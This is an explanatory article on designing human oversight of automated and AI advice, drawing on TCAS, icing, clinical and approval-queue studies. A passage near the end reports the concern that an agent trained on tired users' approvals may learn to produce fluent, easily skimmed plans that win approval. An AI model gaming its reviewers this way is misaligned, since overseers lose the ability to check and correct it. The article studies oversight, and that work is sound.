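A status display shows the situation and leaves the response to the person, while a command display recommends the response. TCAS uses both. Its traffic advisories show the situation, and its resolution advisories are commands. According to a NASA presentation, designers can also vary how much a status display does for its user. It might show every nearby aircraft, or the software might already have made a judgement for the pilot by showing only the one most likely to be a threat.

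The choice between status and command displays matters when ice forms on an aircraft. Pilots normally lower the nose if ice stalls the wing, but if it stalls the tailplane, the usual recovery is to pull the nose up, which would make a wing stall worse. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both kinds of display for this problem in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, using a simulated decision aid rather than modern AI.

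Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do. The information was correct 70% of the time. The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002, *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*).

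Bragg and colleagues don't separate those rates by display. But Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm when it was displayed as a command, and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

If these percentages apply to all the icing approaches, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time would have stalled in about 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots with no aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. The 83% is rough, because pilots might follow a more reliable aid more readily and so stall even more often when it is wrong.

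Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues are less strict. They suggest commands for urgent problems such as a stall, even if some commands will be wrong, and status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would be very harmful.

A designer can put numbers on this trade-off. Let g be the number of percentage points by which a command beats a status display when the advice is right, and c the number by which it does worse when the advice is wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, the command is better when the share of advice that is right exceeds

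c ÷ (g + c).

Suppose staff given correct advice act properly in 95% of cases with a command and 85% with a status display. When the advice is wrong, they act properly in 20% of cases with a command and 60% with a status display. The command's gain when the advice is right (g) is then 10 percentage points and its loss when the advice is wrong (c) is 40, so the command is better only if the advice is right more than 80% of the time. With very little time, people may be unable to turn a status display into an action. That raises g and lowers c, so a command can be better than a status display even when the advice is less reliable.

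### A recommendation or a flag

The wording of AI advice can have a similar effect even when nobody is in a hurry. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each described a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers randomly varied his race and whether the text identified him as Muslim. Participants could send medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

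One group had no AI advice. The others had advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained either to treat the men alike or to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"), or no flag if the model selected medical help.

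Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. With recommendations from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25). At that ratio, clinicians who called the police for 30 of 100 white men would call them for about 40 of 100 African-American men in the same situation. With flags from the same model, the odds ratio was 1.12, not significantly different from equal treatment.

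Adam and colleagues also measured how much the AI's suggestion to call the police raised the odds that a participant did so. An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

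The flag greatly reduced the biased model's influence, but it also reduced the unbiased model's. The unbiased flag had no statistically significant effect on non-experts, so a hospital that bought a good model and displayed its advice as flags might get little benefit from it. Clinicians responded to the unbiased flags but not to the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have found the biased model's frequent advice to call the police unreasonable.

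The evidence that flags have less influence is stronger than the evidence that they remove bias. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the fall in clinicians' racial gap, from 1.54 to 1.12, could be chance, but that the fall in how far they followed the biased model, from 2.82 to 0.87, is too large to be chance. The experiment also varied more than the wording, because a recommendation appeared for every call and a flag only for some. The researchers did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so the results can't show which style led to better ones.

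*Owning Decisions*, an article on responsibility for AI-supported decisions, argues that systems that describe a situation without recommending an action can still favour certain goals and values. A screen that flags the risk of violence but not the risk that a police visit will harm the patient pushes the decision towards sending the police.

### How TCAS got a clearer command

Commands can also fail because people misunderstand them. *CP115 (LOLO) Evaluation Report* (Arino, Vallauri and colleagues, 2007), a study for EUROCONTROL, traces one such failure through two versions of TCAS. An early version used the words "Reduce climb, reduce climb" to tell pilots to climb more slowly. Some apparently heard only "climb" and climbed faster. Version 7.0 replaced the phrase with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which removed the word "climb" but no longer told pilots which way to go.

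Pilots then had to get the direction from the display, which could also mislead them. It marked the permitted vertical speeds with a green arc. If a pilot climbing fast had to slow the climb to 1,000 feet a minute, the arc still lay among the climbing speeds, although the correct action was to push the nose down. In February 2005 a pilot who got this advisory increased the climb to more than 6,000 feet a minute and reached the same altitude as the other aircraft, 1.6 nautical miles away. Arino and colleagues considered the position of the arc the main cause of such errors, and estimated that the errors would cause one collision in Europe every 15 years.

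Before version 7.1, the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS II used the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" for four possible target speeds. In tests, about half the pilots did nothing when they heard "Adjust" without seeing the display, despite airlines' efforts to teach them that "adjust means reduce". Version 7.1 changed the instruction to "Level off, level off" and replaced the four target speeds with a single target of zero.

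Nineteen airline pilots then tried both versions in a more realistic simulator, and 18 preferred "Level off". They began responding to "Level off" after about 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 3 to 4.5 seconds for most "Adjust" advisories. In one comparison with identical displays, pilots still reacted about a second sooner to "Level off", so the words themselves seem to have helped. One native English speaker responded to "Adjust" by descending faster when he should have slowed his descent, until his colleague warned him. But these pilots knew that a new advisory was coming and had up to seven in a short session, so their reactions were probably faster than on an ordinary flight.

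The simpler command is less precise. A pilot may have to level off hundreds of feet before the assigned altitude, and in simulations the risk of collision rose slightly when an aircraft had conflicts with two others at once. Such conflicts are very rare, and the overall risk fell.

EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012) reports up to 23 incorrect responses a year to "Adjust". European rules required version 7.1 on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015.

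It is harder to establish whether responses improved in real flights, because the later radar study has no recordings from before the change. A rough comparison suggests that they did. The 15 opposite responses over France in 2004 and 2005 occurred in 3.93 million flight hours. At that rate, the nine million hours in the radar study would contain about 34. Michalski and Drozdowski found about ten, using the scoring that allows for reaction time. However, the two studies covered different airspace and used different methods to find cases, and pilot training may also have improved.

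The commands "climb" and "descend" are hard to misread, yet pilots in the radar study failed to follow most of them correctly, however long the advisories lasted, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. An organisation whose commands are already clear should therefore look at other conditions, such as whether people believe the advice and have practised the response.

### Explanations and confidence scores

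An explanation helps people tell good advice from bad only if it would look different when the advice was wrong. With the rewritten alert, the nurse can count the patient's breaths and may find that a loose sensor caused the high reading. An explanation such as "This patient's pattern resembles earlier deteriorations" would not help, because it would be equally true of many false alarms.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explaining an AI's advice helped people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

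Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe the results on explanations as mixed and dependent on context. They criticise systems that recommend an answer and then justify it, since the justification can persuade users. One alternative they discuss is to show evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending any. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and they acknowledge that users won't necessarily think harder when a system does less for them.

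A buyer who looks only at final accuracy can mistake a persuasive explanation for a helpful one. Suppose an aid for yes-or-no decisions is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, staff follow 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% and 65%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 25, so staff have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Yet their final decisions improve from 74% correct to 79%, because they agree more often with an aid that is usually right. If the aid's accuracy later fell below 60% and staff kept following its advice at the same rates, the explanations would make final decisions less accurate.

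Confidence scores have to be calibrated, meaning that advice marked 90% turns out to be right about 90% of the time. A hospital can check this on past cases. But a calibrated score can still be useless. If an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100 and marks every one "80%", the scores don't help staff decide which cases to check.

Suppose the aid marks 60 of those cases "95%" and is right in 57, and marks the other 40 "58%" and is right in 23. Staff who carefully check only the 40 can find 17 of the 20 errors with less than half the work of checking all 100. The other three errors will probably get through, because a high score discourages staff from checking, even when the aid is wrong. A hospital could show the aid's record on similar earlier cases beside the score, which helped people in Wang's study. It should also check a random sample of the high-scoring cases.

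A follow-up to the icing experiment supports showing confidence scores that change with the case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave one group of instructor pilots only the aid's overall reliability and another a continually updated estimate of its confidence. Pilots with the updated estimate had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. The aid was again simulated, and the confidence statements in a modern language model's fluent prose may not be calibrated at all.

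Gaube and colleagues write that explanations and information about uncertainty may be necessary for effective oversight. Neither is enough on its own. A nurse who is told an alert has a 25% chance of being true still needs to know whether the hospital wants a response at 10% or at 50%, and a doctor who sees a low score needs time to check.

### Advice that people follow only in part

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that the advice designers usually choose, which would be best if people followed all of it, can be the wrong choice when a plan has several steps. People may follow the first step and then return to their old habits in a situation where those habits work badly.

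Take a hypothetical hospital where 70 of every 100 patients recover on the usual drug. A new drug would raise that to 90, provided the doctor halves the dose on the second day. If the doctor starts the new drug but does not halve the dose, only 20 recover. The hospital's software recommends the new drug on day one and the lower dose on day two, and doctors follow each piece of advice 60% of the time. The outcome for 100 patients is then:

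- 40 stay on the usual drug, and 28 of them recover (40 × 0.7).
- 36 get the new drug and the lower dose, and 32.4 recover (36 × 0.9).
- 24 get the new drug at the full dose, and 4.8 recover (24 × 0.2).

About 65 patients recover, five fewer than if the software had given no advice. Doctors would have to follow the advice more than 71% of the time for the new drug to do any good.

Suppose 78 patients recover with another drug, which is given in a single dose and so needs no second decision. This drug is often better than the new one in a real hospital, although it would be worse in a perfect one.

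| Share of advice that doctors follow | Patients who recover: two-step drug | Patients who recover: single-dose drug |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 78 |
| 90% | 82 | 77 |
| 80% | 75 | 76 |
| 60% | 65 | 75 |

The software should recommend the single-dose drug unless doctors follow its advice more than about 83% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call recommendations that account for how often people follow them "adherence-aware". In their own small example, a plan is 10% better than usual practice if people always follow it, but worse than usual practice if they follow it less than 95% of the time. They also prove that, for any level of adherence below 100%, ignoring adherence can cause an arbitrarily large loss in some problems.

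Following only some of the advice can also help. If the software's second step is wrong and the doctor's usual practice is sound, combining the two can work better than relying on either alone. The basic model assumes that doctors depart from the advice at random and are equally likely to do so at every step, but they may well ignore it mainly when they have information that the software lacks. A hospital should therefore measure how often staff follow each step and what happens when they don't.

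The designer can then change the plan as well as the recommendation. In the example, the software could offer the new drug only as a single prescription that already includes the lower dose for day two. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where packers often rejected the software's choice of box. Researchers changed the recommendations for orders where a rejection was likely, which cut packing time by 4.5%.

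TCAS version 7.1 can change its advice during an encounter if only one crew follows it. If one crew obeys "descend" while the other ignores "climb" and also descends, following the original advice becomes dangerous. Version 7.0 sometimes failed to change its instructions in such cases, as many as seven times a year according to EUROCONTROL. Version 7.1 checks whether the other aircraft is complying and, if it isn't, can tell the crew that is descending as instructed to "Climb, climb NOW". That crew should respond within 2.5 seconds, half the time allowed for a first advisory.

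## Deciding whether a person should approve each action

Pilots have 2.5 seconds to start obeying a reversed TCAS advisory, so nobody would design the system to ask a controller's permission first. It is usually less obvious whether a person should approve what a machine proposes. A designer can start with two questions: is there time for a person to decide, and does the person's decision improve the result? If there is no time, correct advice comes to nothing while it waits. If the person adds nothing, the organisation pays for a check that doesn't work and may trust it anyway. (Some laws require human review whatever the answers.)

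### Is there time to decide?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for answering the question about time, which it developed for fires in nuclear plants. A fire can disable controls in the main control room, so an operator may have to walk to a valve and turn it by hand. The equipment is conventional, but the method suits any machine that gives advice, because it only compares two lengths of time. In guidelines written with the Electric Power Research Institute in 2012, the NRC defines them as follows:

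- The time window runs from the start of the event until action no longer helps.
- The delay runs from the start of the event until the operators acknowledge the alarm or other cue.
- The time available is the window minus the delay.
- The time required is the time to diagnose the problem and decide, plus the time to act, including travel, finding tools and putting on protective clothing.

Time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required × 100%

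Suppose the load on a power line is rising and will reach the line's limit in 12 minutes. Software warns the control room, and an operator has to switch some of the load to another line. Company rules require a supervisor's consent.

| Step | Minutes with approval | Minutes with standing authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 1 | 1 |
| Check it | 3 | 3 |
| Reach the supervisor | 6 | – |
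| Agree on the action | 2 | – |
| Switch the load | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |
| Time until the line reaches its limit | 12 | 12 |
| Margin | −4 | +4 |

With approval, the line reaches its limit four minutes before the operator has finished. Software that got the operator's attention instantly would save one minute and still leave the action three minutes late. Getting permission takes eight minutes, half the total. Standing authorisation, which is permission given in advance to act when stated conditions are met, removes those eight minutes. (The NRC's formula counts the minute of noticing as delay, so the margin is then 4 ÷ 7, or 57%.)

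People can easily leave permission out of such a calculation, because on paper it is only a signature. In a 2022 guide to analysing human error, the NRC lists external permission among the things a task may have to wait for, and it counts coordination between teams as part of the time required.

#### Why slow cases matter

Many crews can miss the limit even when the average margin is four minutes. Suppose ten crews with standing authorisation try the switching in a drill. Eight take 6 minutes, and two take 16 because they have to find the key to a locked cabinet. The average is 8 minutes, as in the table, but the two slower crews miss the limit.

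The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but the action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. In an example from the 2012 guidelines, the fastest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes and all 65 crews tested finish within 35, so the analyst should use 35 minutes.

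A single cautious figure is still cruder than the full range of times. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) describes how to calculate the chance that the time required exceeds the time available when both vary. Suppose the time required averages 8 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, and the time available averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2. If both follow a bell curve and vary independently, the action comes too late in about 13% of cases. Training that cut the standard deviation of the time required from 3 minutes to 1, without changing the average, would reduce that to about 4%. The NRC model the paper builds on then adds the chance of a mistake in thinking, since a crew with plenty of time can still choose the wrong action.

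#### Timing a drill

Guesses about how long people take are often too optimistic, so the NRC wants plants to time a demonstration. Another organisation could adapt its advice like this:

1. Pick the crew at random, and don't limit the choice to people who have just had the training.
2. Leave keys, radios and protective clothing where they normally are, and start people from where they normally work.
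3. Show the operators the alarms they would really get, and let them work out what is wrong.
4. Time each step separately, including an unannounced call to the person who has to give permission.
5. Add time for whatever the drill leaves out, such as smoke, noise, a faulty radio or a stiff handle.

People with other duties in the same emergency shouldn't count as available. The NRC applies this rule to members of a plant's fire brigade, and it seems just as sensible for a supervisor who will be directing the response when the request for approval arrives.

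An expert panel for the NRC once suggested that the time available should be at least twice the time a response takes in a demonstration. The NRC presents that figure as an illustration, not a rule. Even with standing authorisation, the power company would fall short of it, because the response would take 8 minutes and the company has only 12, not 16. If the operator could switch the load remotely in one minute instead of four, the total would fall to 5 minutes and the company would have more than twice the time it needs.

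When no such change is possible, the action may have to be automatic. The American nuclear industry has a standard for this choice, ANS-58.8. It sets time requirements for deciding whether operators may perform a safety action or an automatic system must, according to a summary of an older edition in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards.

### When requests form a queue

The power company's calculation assumes that the supervisor has nothing else to approve. If requests arrive at random, some come while the reviewer is still dealing with others. Suppose one person takes three minutes on average to review a request, and so can handle 20 an hour. In the standard model of a queue with a single server, the average time from a request's arrival to a decision is

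1 ÷ (requests the reviewer can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour).

At 18 requests an hour, this is 1 ÷ (20 − 18), or half an hour, even though each review takes only three minutes. At 30 an hour, the backlog grows by about ten requests every hour.

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision, one reviewer | Average time to a decision, two reviewers sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|
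| 10 | 6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 30 | grows without end | 6.9 minutes |

At 18 requests an hour, only 28% are settled within ten minutes, even though the reviewer is idle a tenth of the time. If ten minutes is the limit, the unit needs more staff, which a manager who looks only at workload might miss. A second reviewer brings the average time to settle a request below four minutes.

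In the model, review times vary widely. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average time from request to decision at 18 requests an hour would be 16.5 minutes instead of 30. Real requests tend to come in bursts, because one fault can set off many alarms, and bursts lengthen the waits.

#### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can produce requests faster than any control room. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who have to approve one prompt after another to keep an agent working. They develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The queue then disappears because they check each request less carefully. A reviewer who faces 30 requests an hour can keep up by spending 90 seconds on each instead of three minutes, and the log will show no backlog.

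For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, reviewers may be paying less attention. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers could also just leave the window open for longer.

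A better remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. An organisation can list the actions an agent may take alone, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and require approval only for consequential steps. If that cuts requests from 18 an hour to 10, the average time to a decision falls from 30 minutes to 6 with no new staff. The agent can also finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they fit. This is safe only if none of the changes take effect before the review.

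#### The pace of targeting in the Iran war

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds, which sounds far too fast for anyone to check.

But reviewers work in parallel. If each target took half an hour of one person's time, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which about 21 people working around the clock could complete in a day. They would need some colleagues in reserve to avoid a queue. Staff may also have examined many of the targets before the war. The pace alone therefore doesn't show that the reviews were hasty. An investigator would need to know how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected.

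More time would not help a reviewer who checks a target against the same wrong data that was used to select it. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. If the file wrongly listed the school as a military building, a reviewer with only that file would have approved the strike whether the review took half a minute or half an hour.

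### Deciding in a hurry

People who have just enough time to decide may still decide worse than they would with more time. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the wrong advice.

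With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in frequency. It still suggests that an auditor who only counts overturned answers may overlook some of the harm from haste. A doctor who raises an estimate of tumour cells from 30% to 35% and one who raises it from 30% to 60% have both followed wrong advice, but the second mistake is more likely to change the treatment.

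In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful. People who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who didn't. A hospital should therefore test a display of AI advice at the pace of the ward where staff will use it.

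Relying on AI advice can be sensible when time is short. Suppose a doctor is right in 90% of cases when given ten minutes for each and 70% when given one minute, while the AI is right in 85%. With one minute, the doctor does better to follow the AI. But if the doctor accepts all of its advice, the accuracy is 85%, the same as with no doctor. An approval step can therefore fit within the deadline and still add nothing, because the person can meet the deadline only by agreeing.

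### Does the person improve the result?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The losses were in tasks where people had to decide something. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive but not clearly different from zero. The combination beat both the person and the AI when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice.

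Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combination of person and AI with the better of the two alone, and a better AI raises that standard. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to infer from their result that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose people are right in 80% of cases, an old AI in 70%, and the two together in 84%. A new AI is right in 95% of cases, and people working with it in 90%. The combination's decisions have improved by six points, but it has gone from four points above the better partner to five points below it, so requiring a person's approval now makes decisions less accurate than letting the AI act alone.

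The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most work on modern language models, but some later results look similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers had written its prompts carefully, and the cases were tidy summaries of a kind doctors don't have at the bedside.

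Agarwal and colleagues concluded from their experiment with radiologists that, unless people can learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own properly, it is usually better to give each case to either a person or the AI than to a person assisted by AI.

A Swedish breast-screening trial reported by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues in 2025 supports a less drastic division of labour. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk, one radiologist read every scan, and a second read only those with the highest scores. Among about 106,000 women, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. The AI group had a similar rate of false positives and needed 44% fewer readings. Its radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from assigning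 readers differently.

#### What an approval step is worth

An organisation can estimate the value of approval from its own figures:

value = (wrong actions caught × harm of each) − (right actions blocked × cost of each) − cost of reviewing.

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions. Carrying out a wrong action counts as 100 units of loss, blocking a right one as 5, and each review as 0.5. Reviewers catch half of the wrong actions and block 2% of the right ones.

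| | 20 wrong actions, review all | 5 wrong actions, review all | 5 wrong actions, review the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions caught | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Harm prevented | 1,000 | 250 | 200 |
| Cost of blocking right actions | 98 | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of reviewing | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Net value | +402 | −350 | +140 |

Reviewing every action is worthwhile when the agent makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 actions, but not when it makes five. If a software check can pick out 100 actions that contain four of those five mistakes, as in the last column, reviewing only those 100 is worthwhile.

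Whether a person should approve each action also depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Reviewing the other 900 actions takes about 540 units and catches half a mistake on average, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 1,080 units of harm. An agent with access to a hospital's prescriptions could do that much harm, but one that sorts invitations is very unlikely to. These figures assume that reviewers catch half of the mistakes however rare mistakes are. People who almost never see a mistake tend to miss a larger share of them, and testing reviewers with planted errors can show how much larger.

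### Approval, veto, automatic action or no automation

Asking for approval is only one way to divide a decision between a person and a machine. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. They also pointed out that the level can differ for gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, so a designer can fully automate the search for problems and leave the choice of remedy to a person.

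| Arrangement | If nobody responds | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | There is time, and people catch costly mistakes | Queues and routine consent |
| Veto within a time limit | The machine acts | Inaction is dangerous, and a person can sometimes spot a mistake quickly | The time limit is too short to check anything |
| Automatic action, later review | The machine has already acted | There is no time, or the action is easy to undo | A fault can repeat many times before the review |
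| No automation | A person acts or nobody does | Checking the machine takes as long as doing the task, or the machine adds errors | Slow or inconsistent decisions |

Approval and veto can look the same on a screen, with one button for yes and one for no. They differ when the reviewer is asleep, busy or cut off. The designer therefore has to decide whether it is worse to carry out a wrong action or to miss a right one. If p is the share of the machine's proposals that are right, W the harm from a wrong action and M the harm from missing a right one, then acting by default is better when

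p > W ÷ (W + M).

This is the same rule as the threshold for answering an alarm. In the power line example, suppose switching the load needlessly does 1 unit of harm and letting the line reach its limit does 20. The software should act by default if more than about 5% of its proposals are right. If instead a wrong action does 20 units of harm and failing to take a right one does 1, the software should wait for consent unless it is right more than 95% of the time.

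A veto also has to allow enough time to check the action. If checking takes three minutes and the person has 20 seconds to object, the system is in effect acting automatically, though the operator will probably still be blamed for not objecting.

Letting an agent act automatically and reviewing its actions later suits work that people can undo, such as edits to a copy of a document. The damage from a fault depends on how quickly it repeats. An agent that wrongly archives one file an hour will have archived 24 by the next daily review, while one that archives a file every second will have archived 86,400. Limiting the number of actions between reviews can therefore help more than promising to review carefully.

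#### Automatic collision avoidance

An older aviation system shows when organisations have been willing to give up prior approval. Many Airbus aircraft can fly a TCAS resolution advisory automatically. Airbus (2023) says it developed the function to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions by crews.

Airbus's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes the sequence. A traffic advisory arms the function. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot climbs or descends at a rate 200 feet a minute inside the edge of the range that TCAS permits, so the manoeuvre is no stronger than it needs to be. When the conflict is over, the aircraft heads back towards its selected altitude at 1,000 feet a minute. The crew monitor the sequence and can take over at any time. On the scale above, this is automatic action that a person can interrupt.

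In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350 and A380 aircraft, Airbus found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. That is good evidence that pilots accept the function, but not that it prevents collisions. There were probably also few advisories, about 160 if the flights averaged eight hours and advisories were as frequent as in the European radar study.

The safety argument for automatic responses is mostly an inference from how often pilots respond late or weakly when they fly advisories by hand. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, used 80,955 American encounters to estimate how the chance of a response depends on the situation. They then simulated dangerous encounters with those estimates and found that the usual models, which assume the same chance of a response every time, may underestimate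 the risk of collision. An autopilot removes much of that variation. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, made the same case in *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs* and later reported that automatic responses on all aircraft would make reactions more consistent.

IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend approaching an assigned altitude more slowly to avoid unnecessary advisories, and Airbus has also automated this. If a traffic advisory sounds when an aircraft has almost reached its assigned altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent so that nobody has to approve or fly an avoidance manoeuvre.

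Automatic action brings its own faults. The European regulator EASA's safety directive *AD 2014-0050R1* (2014) described one on some A330s that could make the aircraft climb or descend much too fast if the crew switched from one autopilot to the other during the manoeuvre. A watching crew can disconnect the autopilot, so it makes sense to keep pilots as monitors even though the system doesn't wait for their consent. Pilots also have to practise flying advisories by hand. When Airbus published its article, before May 2022, only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function switched on.

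Fighter pilots sometimes cannot approve an action because they are unconscious. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain, and the pilot may pass out while the aircraft dives. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control. Footage published in 2016 shows it rescuing an unconscious student pilot over Arizona while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover.

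The engineers who designed an automatic collision-avoidance system for aircraft ranked avoiding collisions third among their goals, behind doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. They did so because pilots might have switched off a system that kept interrupting them at low altitude. The system waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already, so it rarely displaces a good human decision. The pilot can also override it.

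Both systems perform one well-understood manoeuvre, and performing it unnecessarily usually does little harm. An AI agent that can run any command on a company's computers has neither advantage. A company can get closer to this by limiting the agent to a short list of actions and providing a way to undo each one.

### Does human oversight work?

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests they can't. He also thinks the policies do damage because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). An agency can buy a poor system, have an official sign off on its results, and blame the official when something goes wrong.

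Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both. This would be slow, and a small agency may not have the means to run experiments. But the check would happen before adoption, when people have weeks to think instead of a few minutes per case.

Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight wears down the people who do it, much as Bainbridge warned that plant operators' skills fade. Users also lose track of what the agent is doing. If a developer trains the agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

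The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on older automation and on clinicians supports the claim that people lose skill. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on users' own reports and early studies, and they describe the feedback loop as a possibility. Many of their remedies, such as rotating reviewers and planting errors, come from other fields, and few people have tested them on agents. People may also adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise as they happen.

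They still want to keep the human, because an agent can meet more situations than its developers can test beforehand, and somebody has to judge some of its actions while it is running. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will make oversight unnecessary, since users prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less careful.

There is a good case for keeping a person when that person has information the machine lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did better when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. A hospital that wants its doctors to add something to an AI's reading should show them the history. If reviewers see only what the machine has already used, there is much less reason to expect them to improve on its reading.

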